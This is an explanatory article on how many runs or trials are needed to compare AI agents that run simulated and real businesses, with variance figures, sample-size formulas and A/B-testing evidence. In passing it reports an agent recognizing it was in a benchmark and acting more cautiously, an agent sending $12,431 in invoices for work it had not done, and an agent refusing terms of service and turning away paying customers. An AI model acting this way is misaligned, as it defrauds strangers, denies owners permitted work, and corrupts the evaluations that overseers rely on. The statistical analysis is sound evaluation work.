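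The coefficients of variation in the table understate how much profits vary, because final net worth includes the $80,000 that each agent received at the start. Subtracting that money leaves Opus 4.8 with an average profit of $13,946 and a standard deviation of $36,729, so its coefficient of variation is 2.6 instead of 0.39. The invented shop that earned $100 in an average week had a similar coefficient of 3.

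The table also gives weak evidence that the plus-or-minus figures in Vending-Bench 2 are standard errors rather than standard deviations. Among the ten best models in Business Arena, the median coefficient of variation is about 35%. For the ten leaders of Vending-Bench 2, the median would be about 30% if the figures were standard errors and 14% if they were standard deviations. The evidence is weak because the simulations differ in many ways.

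### How much of one score comes from the agent

Some differences between models are luck, but others would appear again in new runs. For example, MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines for selling without permits, which was most of its average loss of $59,144. Single-run reliability is the share of the variation in single-run scores that comes from lasting differences between agents.

To estimate it, Pan and colleagues separate two variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). The variance within models, W, is the average of the squared standard deviations in the table. It comes to about 1.51 billion, which corresponds to a typical distance of $38,800 between a run and its model's average. The variance between models, B, starts from the variance of the 15 averages, about 2.68 billion. Each average still contains some luck from its ten runs, so they subtract a tenth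 of W, which leaves about 2.53 billion. The reliability of one run is then:

R₁ = B ÷ (B + W) = 2.53 ÷ (2.53 + 1.51) ≈ 0.626

About 63% of the variation in scores from single runs comes from lasting differences between the models, and the other 37% comes from luck. If the results follow a bell curve, two runs of the same model will differ by about $44,000 on average, which is more than half the starting capital.

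Averaging reduces the share of luck, because W shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, k, while B stays the same. This gives the reliability of an average of k runs:

Rₖ = k × R₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

The result is 0.77 for two runs, 0.893 for five and 0.944 for ten. Adding a second run raises it by 0.14, but going from five runs to ten raises it by only 0.05.

Pan and colleagues also tested the ranking without this formula. They randomly split each model's ten runs into two groups of five and ranked the 15 models by their averages in each group. Over 50,000 splits, the average rank correlation between the two groups was 0.898, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. This is close to the formula's 0.893, which is also the correlation expected between two independent sets of five-run averages. The same three models were the top three in 98.7% of the splits, partly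 because third and fourth place were about $38,000 apart.

These numbers depend on which agents take part as well as on the simulation. B is large because the 15 models range from excellent to hopeless. For the three leaders alone, the same calculation gives a single-run reliability of zero, because their averages are closer together than luck alone would typically put them. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but an owner usually has to choose between a few good candidates, and 0.626 greatly overstates how reliable a single run is for that choice.

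### Other simulated businesses

Three other simulations report repeated runs. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. E-Commerce Bench tested 18 models five times each. MerchantBench tested eight models with two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, and ran each pairing three times, for a total of 48 runs. The table gives one steady and one erratic example from each simulation.

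| Simulation | Simulated time | Runs per model and scaffold | Steady example | Erratic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Arena | 30 days | 10 | GPT-5.5, 16% | MiniMax M2.5, 134% |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% | Claude Opus 4.6, 103% |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct, 3% | Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, 55% |
| AutoVend | 180 days | 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 11% | Kimi K3, 46% |

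The percentages are coefficients of variation, and comparisons between rows are only rough because the starting capital makes up a larger share of the final balance in some simulations than in others. Even so, a model's steadiness doesn't seem to carry over reliably from one simulation to another. GPT-5.5 had the steadiest results in Business Arena, but its coefficient in E-Commerce Bench was about 98% because of the two early bankruptcies. Kimi K3's coefficients were more alike, at 38% in Business Arena, 42% in E-Commerce Bench and 46% in AutoVend.

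An agent with a high average can still vary widely between runs. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes had the highest average in MerchantBench, but its coefficient of variation was 55%. With the simpler ReAct scaffold, the same model earned about a third as much.

Three runs give a very poor estimate of how much results vary. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from half to six times the estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated standard deviation of 3% in MerchantBench could therefore be about 20% in reality. With ten runs, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

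E-Commerce Bench goes furthest in removing luck from the market. Customers follow a fixed demand model, and fixed rules decide every supplier's prices and concessions, while a language model only puts the supplier's decisions into words. Chance still affects the results because the same agent can act differently from run to run. Over five runs in this fixed market, Qwen3.7-Max finished with between 6,290 and 358,790 yuan, a 57-fold difference. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome come entirely from the agent's policy and not from chance, but this is right only about chance in the market.

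In AutoVend, Shi, Li and colleagues tested both agents and a fixed set of rules for ordering and pricing, which always makes the same decision in the same situation. The rules' results varied by only 1.1% across three seeds, while the agents' results varied by 11% to 46% within a single seed. Most of the agents' variation therefore seems to come from their own decisions, although an agent that reacts badly to a slow week could turn a small shock in demand into a large loss.

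In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, but their main table reports only one run per model. They chose the run in which the store survived longest under any scaffold, and used net worth and sales to break ties. They disclose this and explain that performance varied substantially, but the table omits each model's average, the spread between its runs and how many of them failed.

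Selecting the best run also favors erratic agents. Suppose two agents both average $10,000, one with a standard deviation of $3,000 and the other with $6,000. If each gets three runs and only the best one counts, the steady agent will score about $12,500 on average and the erratic one about $15,100.

Selected runs can still support conclusions about failure. Five of the seven models in RetailBench went out of business before day 180 even in their longest run, so none of their other runs lasted the full period. All seven selected runs ended with less than the 30,000 they started with.

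### One market, many times

All the runs behind Business Arena's 0.944 took place in the same simulated market, so the figure doesn't measure how results would vary between markets. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and say measuring that variation would require running the models with several seeds.

A model can do well because it happens to suit one particular market. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its margins high and sold less of its stock, while GPT-5.6 Sol sold almost everything at lower margins. A market with more price-conscious buyers might reverse their ranking. With only one market, the calculation counts this kind of luck as a lasting difference between the models.

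Which of two fixed strategies earns more in Business Arena can depend on the seed used to generate the market. Pan and colleagues used ten seeds to compare a strategy that reacted to incidents, such as trouble with a supplier or a shipping route, with one that ignored them. The strategy that reacted earned about $3,600 more on average, but it earned more in only eight of the ten markets.

Suppose, using an invented figure for illustration, that a model's advantage in one market typically differs by $30,000 from its average advantage across all markets. About 0.9 billion of the 2.53 billion variance between models would then come from how well each model suits that market. As a guide to other markets, the ten-run average would have a reliability of 0.61 instead of 0.944, and a thousand more runs in the same market would only raise it to 0.64. One run in each of ten different markets would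 reach 0.87. Someone choosing an agent for a new shop is choosing it for a new market, so the variation between markets matters at least as much as the variation between runs.

### An agent that recognized the test

In November 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had realized it was in Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元, the agent recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. Backlund and Petersson's simulator does generate these three values for each item. When a supplier went out of business, the agent suspected a trap, and it thought customer complaints were exam questions.

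It also traded too cautiously, placing orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth, with an average of $9,628. Andon Labs attributes this only partly to the agent's caution, and the agent also had trouble remembering things. The result was still well above the $5,422 of its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

More runs wouldn't correct for this. If an agent becomes suspicious in every run, its caution lowers all its scores together and counts as a lasting trait in the calculation of reliability. The trait may be real, but it could disappear when the agent believes its customers are real. Recognizing the test could also raise a score, for example if an agent used what it remembered about the demand formula to set its prices. Andon Labs could find the problem because the agent had written down its suspicions, which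 another suspicious agent might not do.

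## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart by profit?

When one agent has earned more than another, the owner wants to know whether it would do so again. The number of runs needed to tell depends on the true difference between the agents' average profits and on how much each agent's profit varies from run to run. A short formula that statisticians use to plan experiments on crops, drugs and websites also works for agents.

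### The formula

Suppose each agent gets n runs and both agents' profits have a standard deviation of σ. Each agent's average profit then has a variance of σ² ÷ n. The variances of independent averages add, so the gap between the two averages has a variance of 2σ² ÷ n and a standard error of σ × √(2 ÷ n).

The usual test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time and is therefore called a test at the 5% level, reports a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the agents do differ, by a true gap of δ, the observed gaps scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The test has 80% power when that point coincides with the threshold of 1.96, which happens when δ equals 2.80 standard errors:

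δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2 ÷ n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of runs per agent:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

The more exact multiplier is 15.68. An owner who wants 90% power replaces 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the multiplier to 21 and the number of runs by a third.

Only the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation matters, so the same table applies to a kiosk and to a supermarket chain.

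| True gap, in standard deviations | Runs per agent for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The owner of the invented shop needs about 140 independent weeks of each agent to detect a gap of $100 a week, but about 565 to detect a gap of $50. Doubling the standard deviation also quadruples the number of runs.

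Two agents seldom vary by exactly the same amount. If their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ²:

n = 7.84 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ δ²

### Fifteen businesses that all lost money

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, is a rare test with many real businesses, fifteen in all. Models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 in capital per business. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Each business also had to offer something customers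 couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money.

| Model | Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
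| Claude Fable 5.2 | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |

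Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and came second with an average loss of $203. Neon came last with an average loss of $256. The standard deviations were about $95 for Astra, $171 for Fable and $73 for Neon.

Astra lost $113 less per business than Fable. The standard error of that gap is the square root of (95² + 171²) ÷ 5, or about $88. The gap divided by its standard error, called the t statistic, is about 1.3. With five businesses on each side, t has to reach about 2.4 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

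If the true gap really were $113, the number of businesses per model for 80% power would be:

n = 7.84 × (95² + 171²) ÷ 113² ≈ 23.5, rounded up to 24

The same calculation for the other pairs gives very different numbers.

| Comparison | Gap in average loss | t | Businesses per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Neon | $167 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Astra and Fable | $113 | 1.3 | 24 |
| Fable and Neon | $54 | 0.6 | 94 |

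Running 94 businesses with each model to tell Fable and Neon apart would cost about $43,000 in total if average losses stayed the same, plus the fees for running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

The gap between Astra and Neon looks real. Of the 252 ways to divide their ten results into two groups of five, only four produce a gap at least as large as the actual one. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would come up 1.6% of the time. This calculation doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve.

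But three models allow three comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If all three models were equally good, at least one pair would pass the 5% test about 12% of the time. A simple and rather strict correction multiplies each probability by the number of comparisons, which turns 1.6% into 4.8%, just under 5%. If Pine & Crew had lost $80 instead of $130, the corrected figure would have been about 7%.

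### A ranking by spending

Even if the gap between Astra and Neon isn't due to chance, it may be weak evidence of which model is better at business. Astra, Neon and Fable all lost money, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten them. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. If each loss is spending minus revenue, Astra spent $89 per business in total, Neon about $282 and Fable about $342. Fable earned back about 41 cents of each dollar it spent and Neon about 9 cents.

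Andon Labs remarked that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." This could be skill, since a manager who sees that a business can't pay for itself within 77 hours is right not to spend much on it. But Faisal also reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help, and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. That sounds more like an agent that was stuck than one that had chosen to do little. Neither would be much use to an owner who wants a working shop, and both would lead to the same small loss.

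The short contest also favors low spending, because an advertisement costs money on the day it runs, while a satisfied customer might not return until January, after the final count. Over a longer run, Fable's spending might pay off or might just lose more money. All fifteen businesses ran during the same few days before Christmas, so the results don't show how the models would rank in March.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Almost every agent slept for most of the contest, and when no agent has revenue, a ranking by profit puts the one that spent least at the top. The result doesn't show that such agents can't earn money, because even if each had a 35% chance of earning something in 72 hours, all seven would earn nothing about 5% of the time. A single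 payment could also have decided the ranking. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and it would have been the only one with revenue if any of them had paid before Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

Sales would separate Fable from Neon better than profit does. Only 22 of the 252 ways to divide their ten businesses (about 9%) give a gap in sales as large as the actual 11 to 1, whereas more than half give a gap in losses as large as the actual one. Economist David McKenzie writes in the World Bank's *My practical tips for designing and analyzing powerful experiments* that the same experiment can have plenty of statistical power for one outcome and very little for another. He recommends measuring outcomes close to the thing that changed. An agent's advertising affects sales fairly directly, but profit also depends on costs, prices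 and refunds. The drawback of using sales is that an owner needs profit, and an agent could increase sales by charging less than its goods cost.

### The same calculation for Business Arena

Business Arena, a simulated export shop in which 15 models had ten runs each, has more data and wider gaps between models. The table shows the formula's results for the averages and standard deviations that Pan and colleagues published.

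| Comparison | Gap in average net worth | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and MiniMax M2.5 (15th) | $167,632 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (3rd) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (4th) | $38,252 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and Claude Fable 5 (3rd) | $24,284 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2nd) | $19,621 | 136 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2nd) and Claude Fable 5 (3rd) | $4,663 | 1,224 |
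| Claude Opus 4.8 (7th) and Claude Opus 4.6 (8th) | $880 | about 23,900 |

The number of runs needed to tell two agents apart ranges from two to almost 24,000 within a single leaderboard. Ten runs per model are more than enough to tell a good agent from a hopeless one. They are also about enough to separate the top three models from the rest, which is consistent with how rarely that group changed when Pan and colleagues split their runs in half. But if the true gap between the top two models is the same as the observed gap, ten runs each give only about a 12% chance of detecting it.

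Large gaps therefore take only a few runs to detect. Pan and colleagues also ran fixed strategies written by experts, which use only information that the agents can see. The best of these finished with $436,195, about $248,000 more than the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading model. That gap is nearly four of the model's standard deviations, so a few runs are enough to establish that it does much worse in this market than a good set of rules.

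Small differences in profit may not be worth detecting. Confirming the $880 difference between the two versions of Opus, about 1% of the starting capital, would take 24,000 runs. That isn't worth paying for just to choose between them, and the cheaper model is the better choice unless there is a reason other than profit to prefer the other. Even 136 runs each for the top two models would be expensive. One Vending-Bench 2 run with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, and at that price the 272 runs would cost about $28,000.

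### Why the observed gap is a poor guide for planning

All these numbers are calculated as if the observed gap were the true one. They are useful for seeing how large an experiment would have to be in principle, but they are a bad basis for planning the next experiment.

In MMM-Bench, a 95% confidence interval for the gap between Astra and Fable runs from about $325 in Astra's favor to about $99 in Fable's. By the formula, a true gap of $325 would require three businesses per model, and a gap of $50 would require 121. If the models are equally good, no number of businesses would be enough to tell them apart. Where the figure of 24 falls in this range is mainly due to luck in the results of fifteen small businesses.

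The standard deviations are just as unreliable. Same Day Funeral Programs accounts for almost half of Fable's total loss. It brought in about $338, more than any other business in the contest, so it must have spent around $840. Without it, Fable's average loss falls from $203 to about $128 and its standard deviation from $171 to $37. Separating Fable from Neon would then seem to take 4 businesses per model instead of 94. Leaving it out because it did badly would be cheating, and a model that occasionally spends $840 on one business may well do it again. But an estimate that depends this much on one business is a poor basis for planning a test.

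People also tend to follow up gaps that look impressive, which biases their estimates upward. Suppose the true gap between two agents is half a standard deviation and each has had five runs. The observed gap must exceed 1.24 standard deviations to pass the test, so every gap that passes in the right direction will be at least about two and a half times the true gap. An owner who uses a gap of 1.24 to plan a follow-up will choose 11 runs per agent when 63 are needed. The follow-up will have a power of about 22%, and the owner will probably conclude that the first result was a fluke.

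A better starting point is the smallest gap that would change the decision. If an owner would switch agents only for an extra $20,000 per Business Arena run, the formula gives about 60 runs per agent, using the typical standard deviation of $38,800. The test will probably miss a smaller gap, but the owner has already decided that such a gap doesn't matter.

### Tiny samples and rare large wins

The formula assumes that the owner knows the standard deviations and that averages follow a bell curve. Neither assumption holds well with a handful of runs.

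Two runs per agent give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the test's threshold has to rise from 1.96 standard errors to 4.3. Despite the figure in the table, comparing the best and worst models in Business Arena with two runs each would therefore have a power of less than 50%, and at least three would be needed. For Astra and Neon, six businesses per model would be safer than five. The correction adds a run or two in most cases, so it hardly matters once the formula gives 20 or more.

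Rare large wins make profit comparisons much less reliable. An agent that loses $200 in 19 out of 20 runs and makes $10,000 in the other earns an average of $310 a run. That is about three times as much as a rival that earns $100 every time, provided the owner can afford the losses. But in five runs, there is a 77% chance that the first agent has no wins at all. The owner then sees five losses of $200 next to five profits of $100. Both samples have a standard deviation of zero, so a test that relies on it will favor the wrong agent and show no uncertainty.

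The owner would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one win. By the formula, telling the two averages apart with 80% power would take about 880 runs, but an owner who has never seen a win can't know that. Simulated vending machines probably don't behave like this, because a full machine can only sell so much. Online businesses might, because most new products fail and a few sell enormously. Andon Labs seems to hope for a success of that kind one day, judging by the name "Make Me a Million".

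Researchers often cap extreme results, for example by replacing every profit above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. This lowers the standard deviation and increases statistical power. But McKenzie and Woodruff (2013), in *What are we learning from business training and entrepreneurship evaluations*, warn that if a program helps a few firms a great deal and most firms hardly at all, capping may remove the effect the experiment is meant to detect. They still prefer capping extreme results to deleting them. For the imaginary agent above, capping the wins at $1,000 would turn an average profit of $310 into an average loss of $140.

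### What experiments on human-run firms could detect

Economists struggled with noisy profits long before AI agents ran businesses. They have run many experiments, often with hundreds of firms, to test whether training or advice makes small firms more profitable, and the results have frequently been too uncertain to tell.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these experiments, which tested AI advice on 640 Kenyan business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements. Half got free access over WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the others got a standard business guide. The adviser answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The owners still made every decision, so the trial measures the value of an AI adviser, not of an agent running the business.

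In the months after the adviser became available, the 322 firms with access reported an average monthly profit of 25,987 shillings and the 318 without it reported 25,699, a gap of about 1% (Otis et al., published version, appendix). The standard deviation across all the firms was 31,157 shillings, which is more than the average. Comparing one month's profit between groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if it is at least about 6,900 shillings, or 27% of the average.

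Otis and colleagues did better than that by surveying the owners three times before the trial and four times during it, and by combining weekly and monthly profit and revenue into one index. They estimated an effect on the index of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. An interval that wide implies 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. A plain comparison would have had the same power only for an effect of 0.22, so the extra surveys and statistical adjustments improved precision about as much as doubling the number of firms would have. Detecting a true effect of 0.05 would still have taken more than 3,000 firms per group.

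The result also depended on a few very successful firms. When Otis and colleagues capped the top 5% of results instead of the top 1%, the estimate fell from 0.05 to −0.01. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but the change in sign makes the average a poor basis for policy.

The small average effect combined larger effects in opposite directions. Owners whose firms had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose firms had been doing well may have done about 15% better. Otis and colleagues had planned this split in advance. When they later corrected for testing several effects at once, the difference between the two groups and the harm to the weaker firms were significant at the 5% level, but the gain for the stronger firms was not. Two shop agents might likewise have nearly equal average profits if one is better in busy locations and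 the other in quiet ones. An owner could then pay for hundreds of runs without learning that each agent is the better choice for some shops.

The measured effects changed little between the two versions of the paper, but the explanation changed. In 2024, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder tasks. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that neither the questions nor the advice explains the difference, and attributes it to which suggestions the owners chose to follow. The researchers could tell from the profits of 640 firms who had gained and who had lost, but to learn why, they had to examine the conversations and what the owners did afterwards.

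Experiments on business training were usually smaller or had more varied participants. McKenzie and Woodruff calculated each experiment's chance of detecting a 25% rise in profit. The table shows four of their calculations.

| Country | Firms offered training | Firms not offered training | Coefficient of variation of profit | Power to detect a 25% rise | Estimated effect on profit, with 95% interval |
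|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 200 in each of two programs | 228 | 0.49 | 99% | −5% (−44% to +33%), existing firms only |
| Mexico | 164 | 711 | 1.51 | 26% at most | +24% (−1% to +56%) |
| Ghana | 47 | 66 | 1.23 | 19% | +54% (−47% to +82%) |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 297 | 148 | 2.69 | 7% | −15% (−62% to +32%) |

The Bosnian experiment had almost no chance of detecting a 25% rise. Its chance of detecting one was only slightly higher than the 5% chance of a false alarm, both because the firms differed greatly and because only 39% of the people offered the course attended. McKenzie and Woodruff note that even 65% attendance, which is about average, multiplies the necessary sample by 2.4. Similarly, if an owner gives an agent a new pricing tool and the agent uses it in only 65% of its runs, the average effect shrinks to 65% of its full size and the owner needs 2.4 times as many runs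 to detect it.

The Sri Lankan experiment's calculated power of 99% looks excellent by comparison, but its interval for existing firms is far wider than that figure would suggest. The power calculation assumed that every participant already had a business, when only about half did. It also used the spread of profits before the training. The experiment had admitted only firms with low profits, so their profits started out similar but could diverge later. Someone who plans an agent experiment from the spread of first-month profits could underestimate the later spread in the same way, because the profits of separate runs tend to diverge over time.

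McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends measuring profits several times at short intervals, so that good and bad months average out. This helps because a firm's profits in two different periods had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.5 in the surveys he examined. With a correlation of 0.4, the average of four surveys has 55% of the variance of a single survey. More surveys can't bring the variance below 40% of a single survey's, because some differences between firms last.

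Owners can't get a large sample by dividing the same sales data into shorter intervals, even if they see sales every minute. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie explains that three monthly profit figures have no more statistical power than one accurate figure for the same three months. More rounds of data help by covering a longer period or reducing measurement error. Splitting an agent's annual profit into 365 daily figures covers no additional time, and the shop's accounts presumably contain few errors already.

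Many readers concluded that business training doesn't work because only one of the 13 randomized experiments in the 2013 review found a statistically significant effect on profit. In the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for “business training doesn’t work”*, McKenzie pooled those results with newer ones and estimated that training raises profits by 10.1%, with a 95% interval from 4.1% to 16.1%. Most of the individual experiments were compatible with this effect but too small to detect it. He thinks even a 4 to 5% rise would be a good return on a course of about five days. If profits have a coefficient of variation of 1, detecting a 5% rise by comparing the two groups' average profits would take about 6,300 firms in each group.

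Pooling experiments is harder with agents, because the experiments have to test roughly the same thing. The International Labour Organization has taught its standard business course since 1977, so experiments many years apart can still contribute to the same estimate. Andon Market switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2 within eight months. Pooling small experiments with each new model will rarely give a precise comparison of any two models, but it could still answer a question that stays relevant as models change, such as whether agents with a certain accounting tool earn more than agents without it.

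## Do conversion rates and A/B tests give stronger evidence?

In a month, a shop produces one profit figure but may get thousands of visits, each of which ends in a purchase or doesn't. An owner who can't pay for dozens of runs can therefore use the conversion rate to compare two versions of a page, a price or an advertisement within a single run. An A/B test makes this comparison most convincing because it assigns visitors to the two versions at random.

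### What random assignment fixes

An A/B test randomly assigns visitors to the old or new version of a site during the same weeks. Both groups are exposed to the same press coverage and find the same goods in stock, so these can't explain a difference between them. Random assignment also tends to balance things nobody recorded, such as how badly people wanted the product when they arrived. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

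Research on advertising suggests how large the error can be without random assignment. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) points out that marketers aim advertisements at likely buyers and time them for holidays and product launches. People who see an advertisement will therefore buy more than others even if it has no effect on them. For example, somebody who searches for "ebay shoes" will probably buy shoes on eBay whether or not eBay pays for an advertisement above the search results.

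One advertisement usually has a tiny effect on sales, so even slight targeting of likely buyers can create a larger difference in sales than the advertisement itself does. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, consider an advertisement that costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 on each extra sale. It pays for itself if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. If the viewers were already one percentage point likelier to buy than everybody else, comparing the two groups would show a difference about 60 times as large as that effect. A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

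### How many clicks a conversion rate needs

The sample-size formula for comparing two agents also works for two versions of a page, with visitors in place of runs. A visit counts as 1 if it ends in a purchase and 0 if it doesn't. With a conversion rate of p, the variance of these ones and zeros is p × (1 − p). For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, each version needs about this many visitors, where δ is the difference between the two rates:

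n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ δ²

In MMM-Bench, the 77-hour contest between fifteen real businesses, Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, according to Faisal. An improvement of 20% would raise that rate to 2.04%, a difference of 0.34 percentage points:

n = 16 × 0.017 × 0.983 ÷ 0.0034² ≈ 23,000

Fable's five businesses made 11 sales in total, which implies about 650 clicks. The test would need 46,000 clicks, about 70 times as many. The businesses spent about $2.60 per click, counting all their costs, so at that rate the test would cost about $120,000.

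The table gives the number of clicks for other improvements, at Fable's rate and at the 4% that Faisal calls typical of businesses run by people.

| Relative improvement | Clicks per version at 1.7% | Clicks per version at 4% | Purchases expected from the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 370,000 | 154,000 | about 6,200 |
| 10% | 92,500 | 38,400 | about 1,550 |
| 20% | 23,100 | 9,600 | about 390 |
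| 50% | 3,700 | 1,500 | about 60 |

The last column hardly depends on the conversion rate, so an owner can skip the formula and count purchases. She needs about 400 purchases per version to detect a 20% improvement, and a shop with 11 sales has far too few.

Fable's 650 clicks show that its conversion rate was below 4%. If the clicks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.9% to 3.0%. But nobody randomly assigned shoppers to Fable's businesses or human-run ones. The typical human-run shop sells different products and has probably existed for longer than 77 hours, so the gap could come from the products or a lack of reputation as well as from Fable's work.

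Small tests can also appear to show very large improvements. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) examines a test, taken from a website of case studies, in which a new page appeared to raise conversions by 337%. Three of 82 visitors had bought from the old page and 12 of 75 from the new one. The p-value was 0.009, which means that two equally good pages would produce a gap at least this large in about 0.9% of tests. Kohavi and colleagues didn't believe the result because they had never seen an improvement close to that size in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft. Detecting a 10% improvement on the old page's rate of 3.7% would take 41,642 visitors per version. With about 80 per version, the test's power, or its chance of detecting such an improvement, was 3%. When power is that low, a statistically significant result has almost an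 even chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

A reader objected in a comment on the paper that the test was large enough, because a true improvement of 337% would take fewer than 40 visitors per version to detect. Kohavi replied that experimenters have to choose the effect they are looking for in advance, and that improvements above 5% are rare. He seems right, since the objection uses the test's own surprising result to show that the test could be trusted. The website later added a note that the test was too small and suggested repeating it.

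### Why revenue is harder to measure

Since an agent can raise conversion by selling below cost, an owner would rather test revenue or profit. Revenue is harder to measure because buyers differ in how much they spend. If a share p of visitors buy something, and the size of their orders has a coefficient of variation of c, then revenue per visitor has this squared coefficient of variation:

(1 + c²) ÷ p − 1

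Setting c to zero gives the value for the conversion rate alone. To detect the same percentage improvement, a test of revenue therefore needs roughly 1 + c² times as many visitors as a test of conversion. It needs twice as many if the standard deviation of order sizes equals the average order, and five times as many if it is double the average. Order sizes at Fable's businesses varied a good deal. Two of the eleven orders, both for funeral programs, brought in almost half of the revenue.

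The best evidence on this problem comes from 25 online advertising experiments that Lewis and Rao ran with Yahoo for large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million, and most reached millions of people. The experiments compared people randomly assigned to see the advertisements with people who were not, and the retail experiments linked each person to purchases in stores as well as online. Few owners will ever have data this good. Yet *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with a measured return of 20% could have lost 30% of its cost or earned 70%.

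The trouble was how much individual purchases varied. In the typical experiment, the standard deviation of sales per person was about ten times the average, because most people bought nothing during the campaign and a few spent a lot. Lewis and Rao work through a representative case. A campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the average person spends $7 at the retailer over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. The retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so the campaign earns a 25% return if it raises sales by $0.35 per person. By the formula, detecting that increase takes:

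n = 16 × 75² ÷ 0.35² ≈ 735,000 people per group

Even this only shows that the campaign had some effect. A campaign that breaks even raises sales by $0.28 per person, so distinguishing it from one with a 25% return means detecting a difference of seven cents. That takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million per group. More generally, Lewis and Rao estimate that an informative experiment often needs more than 10 million person-weeks (one person-week is one person observed for a week).

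Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from one of zero, and none could distinguish 10% from zero. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do that. Observing people for longer doesn't necessarily help, Lewis and colleagues explain, because the effect of an advertisement fades after a while but people's unrelated purchases keep adding noise.

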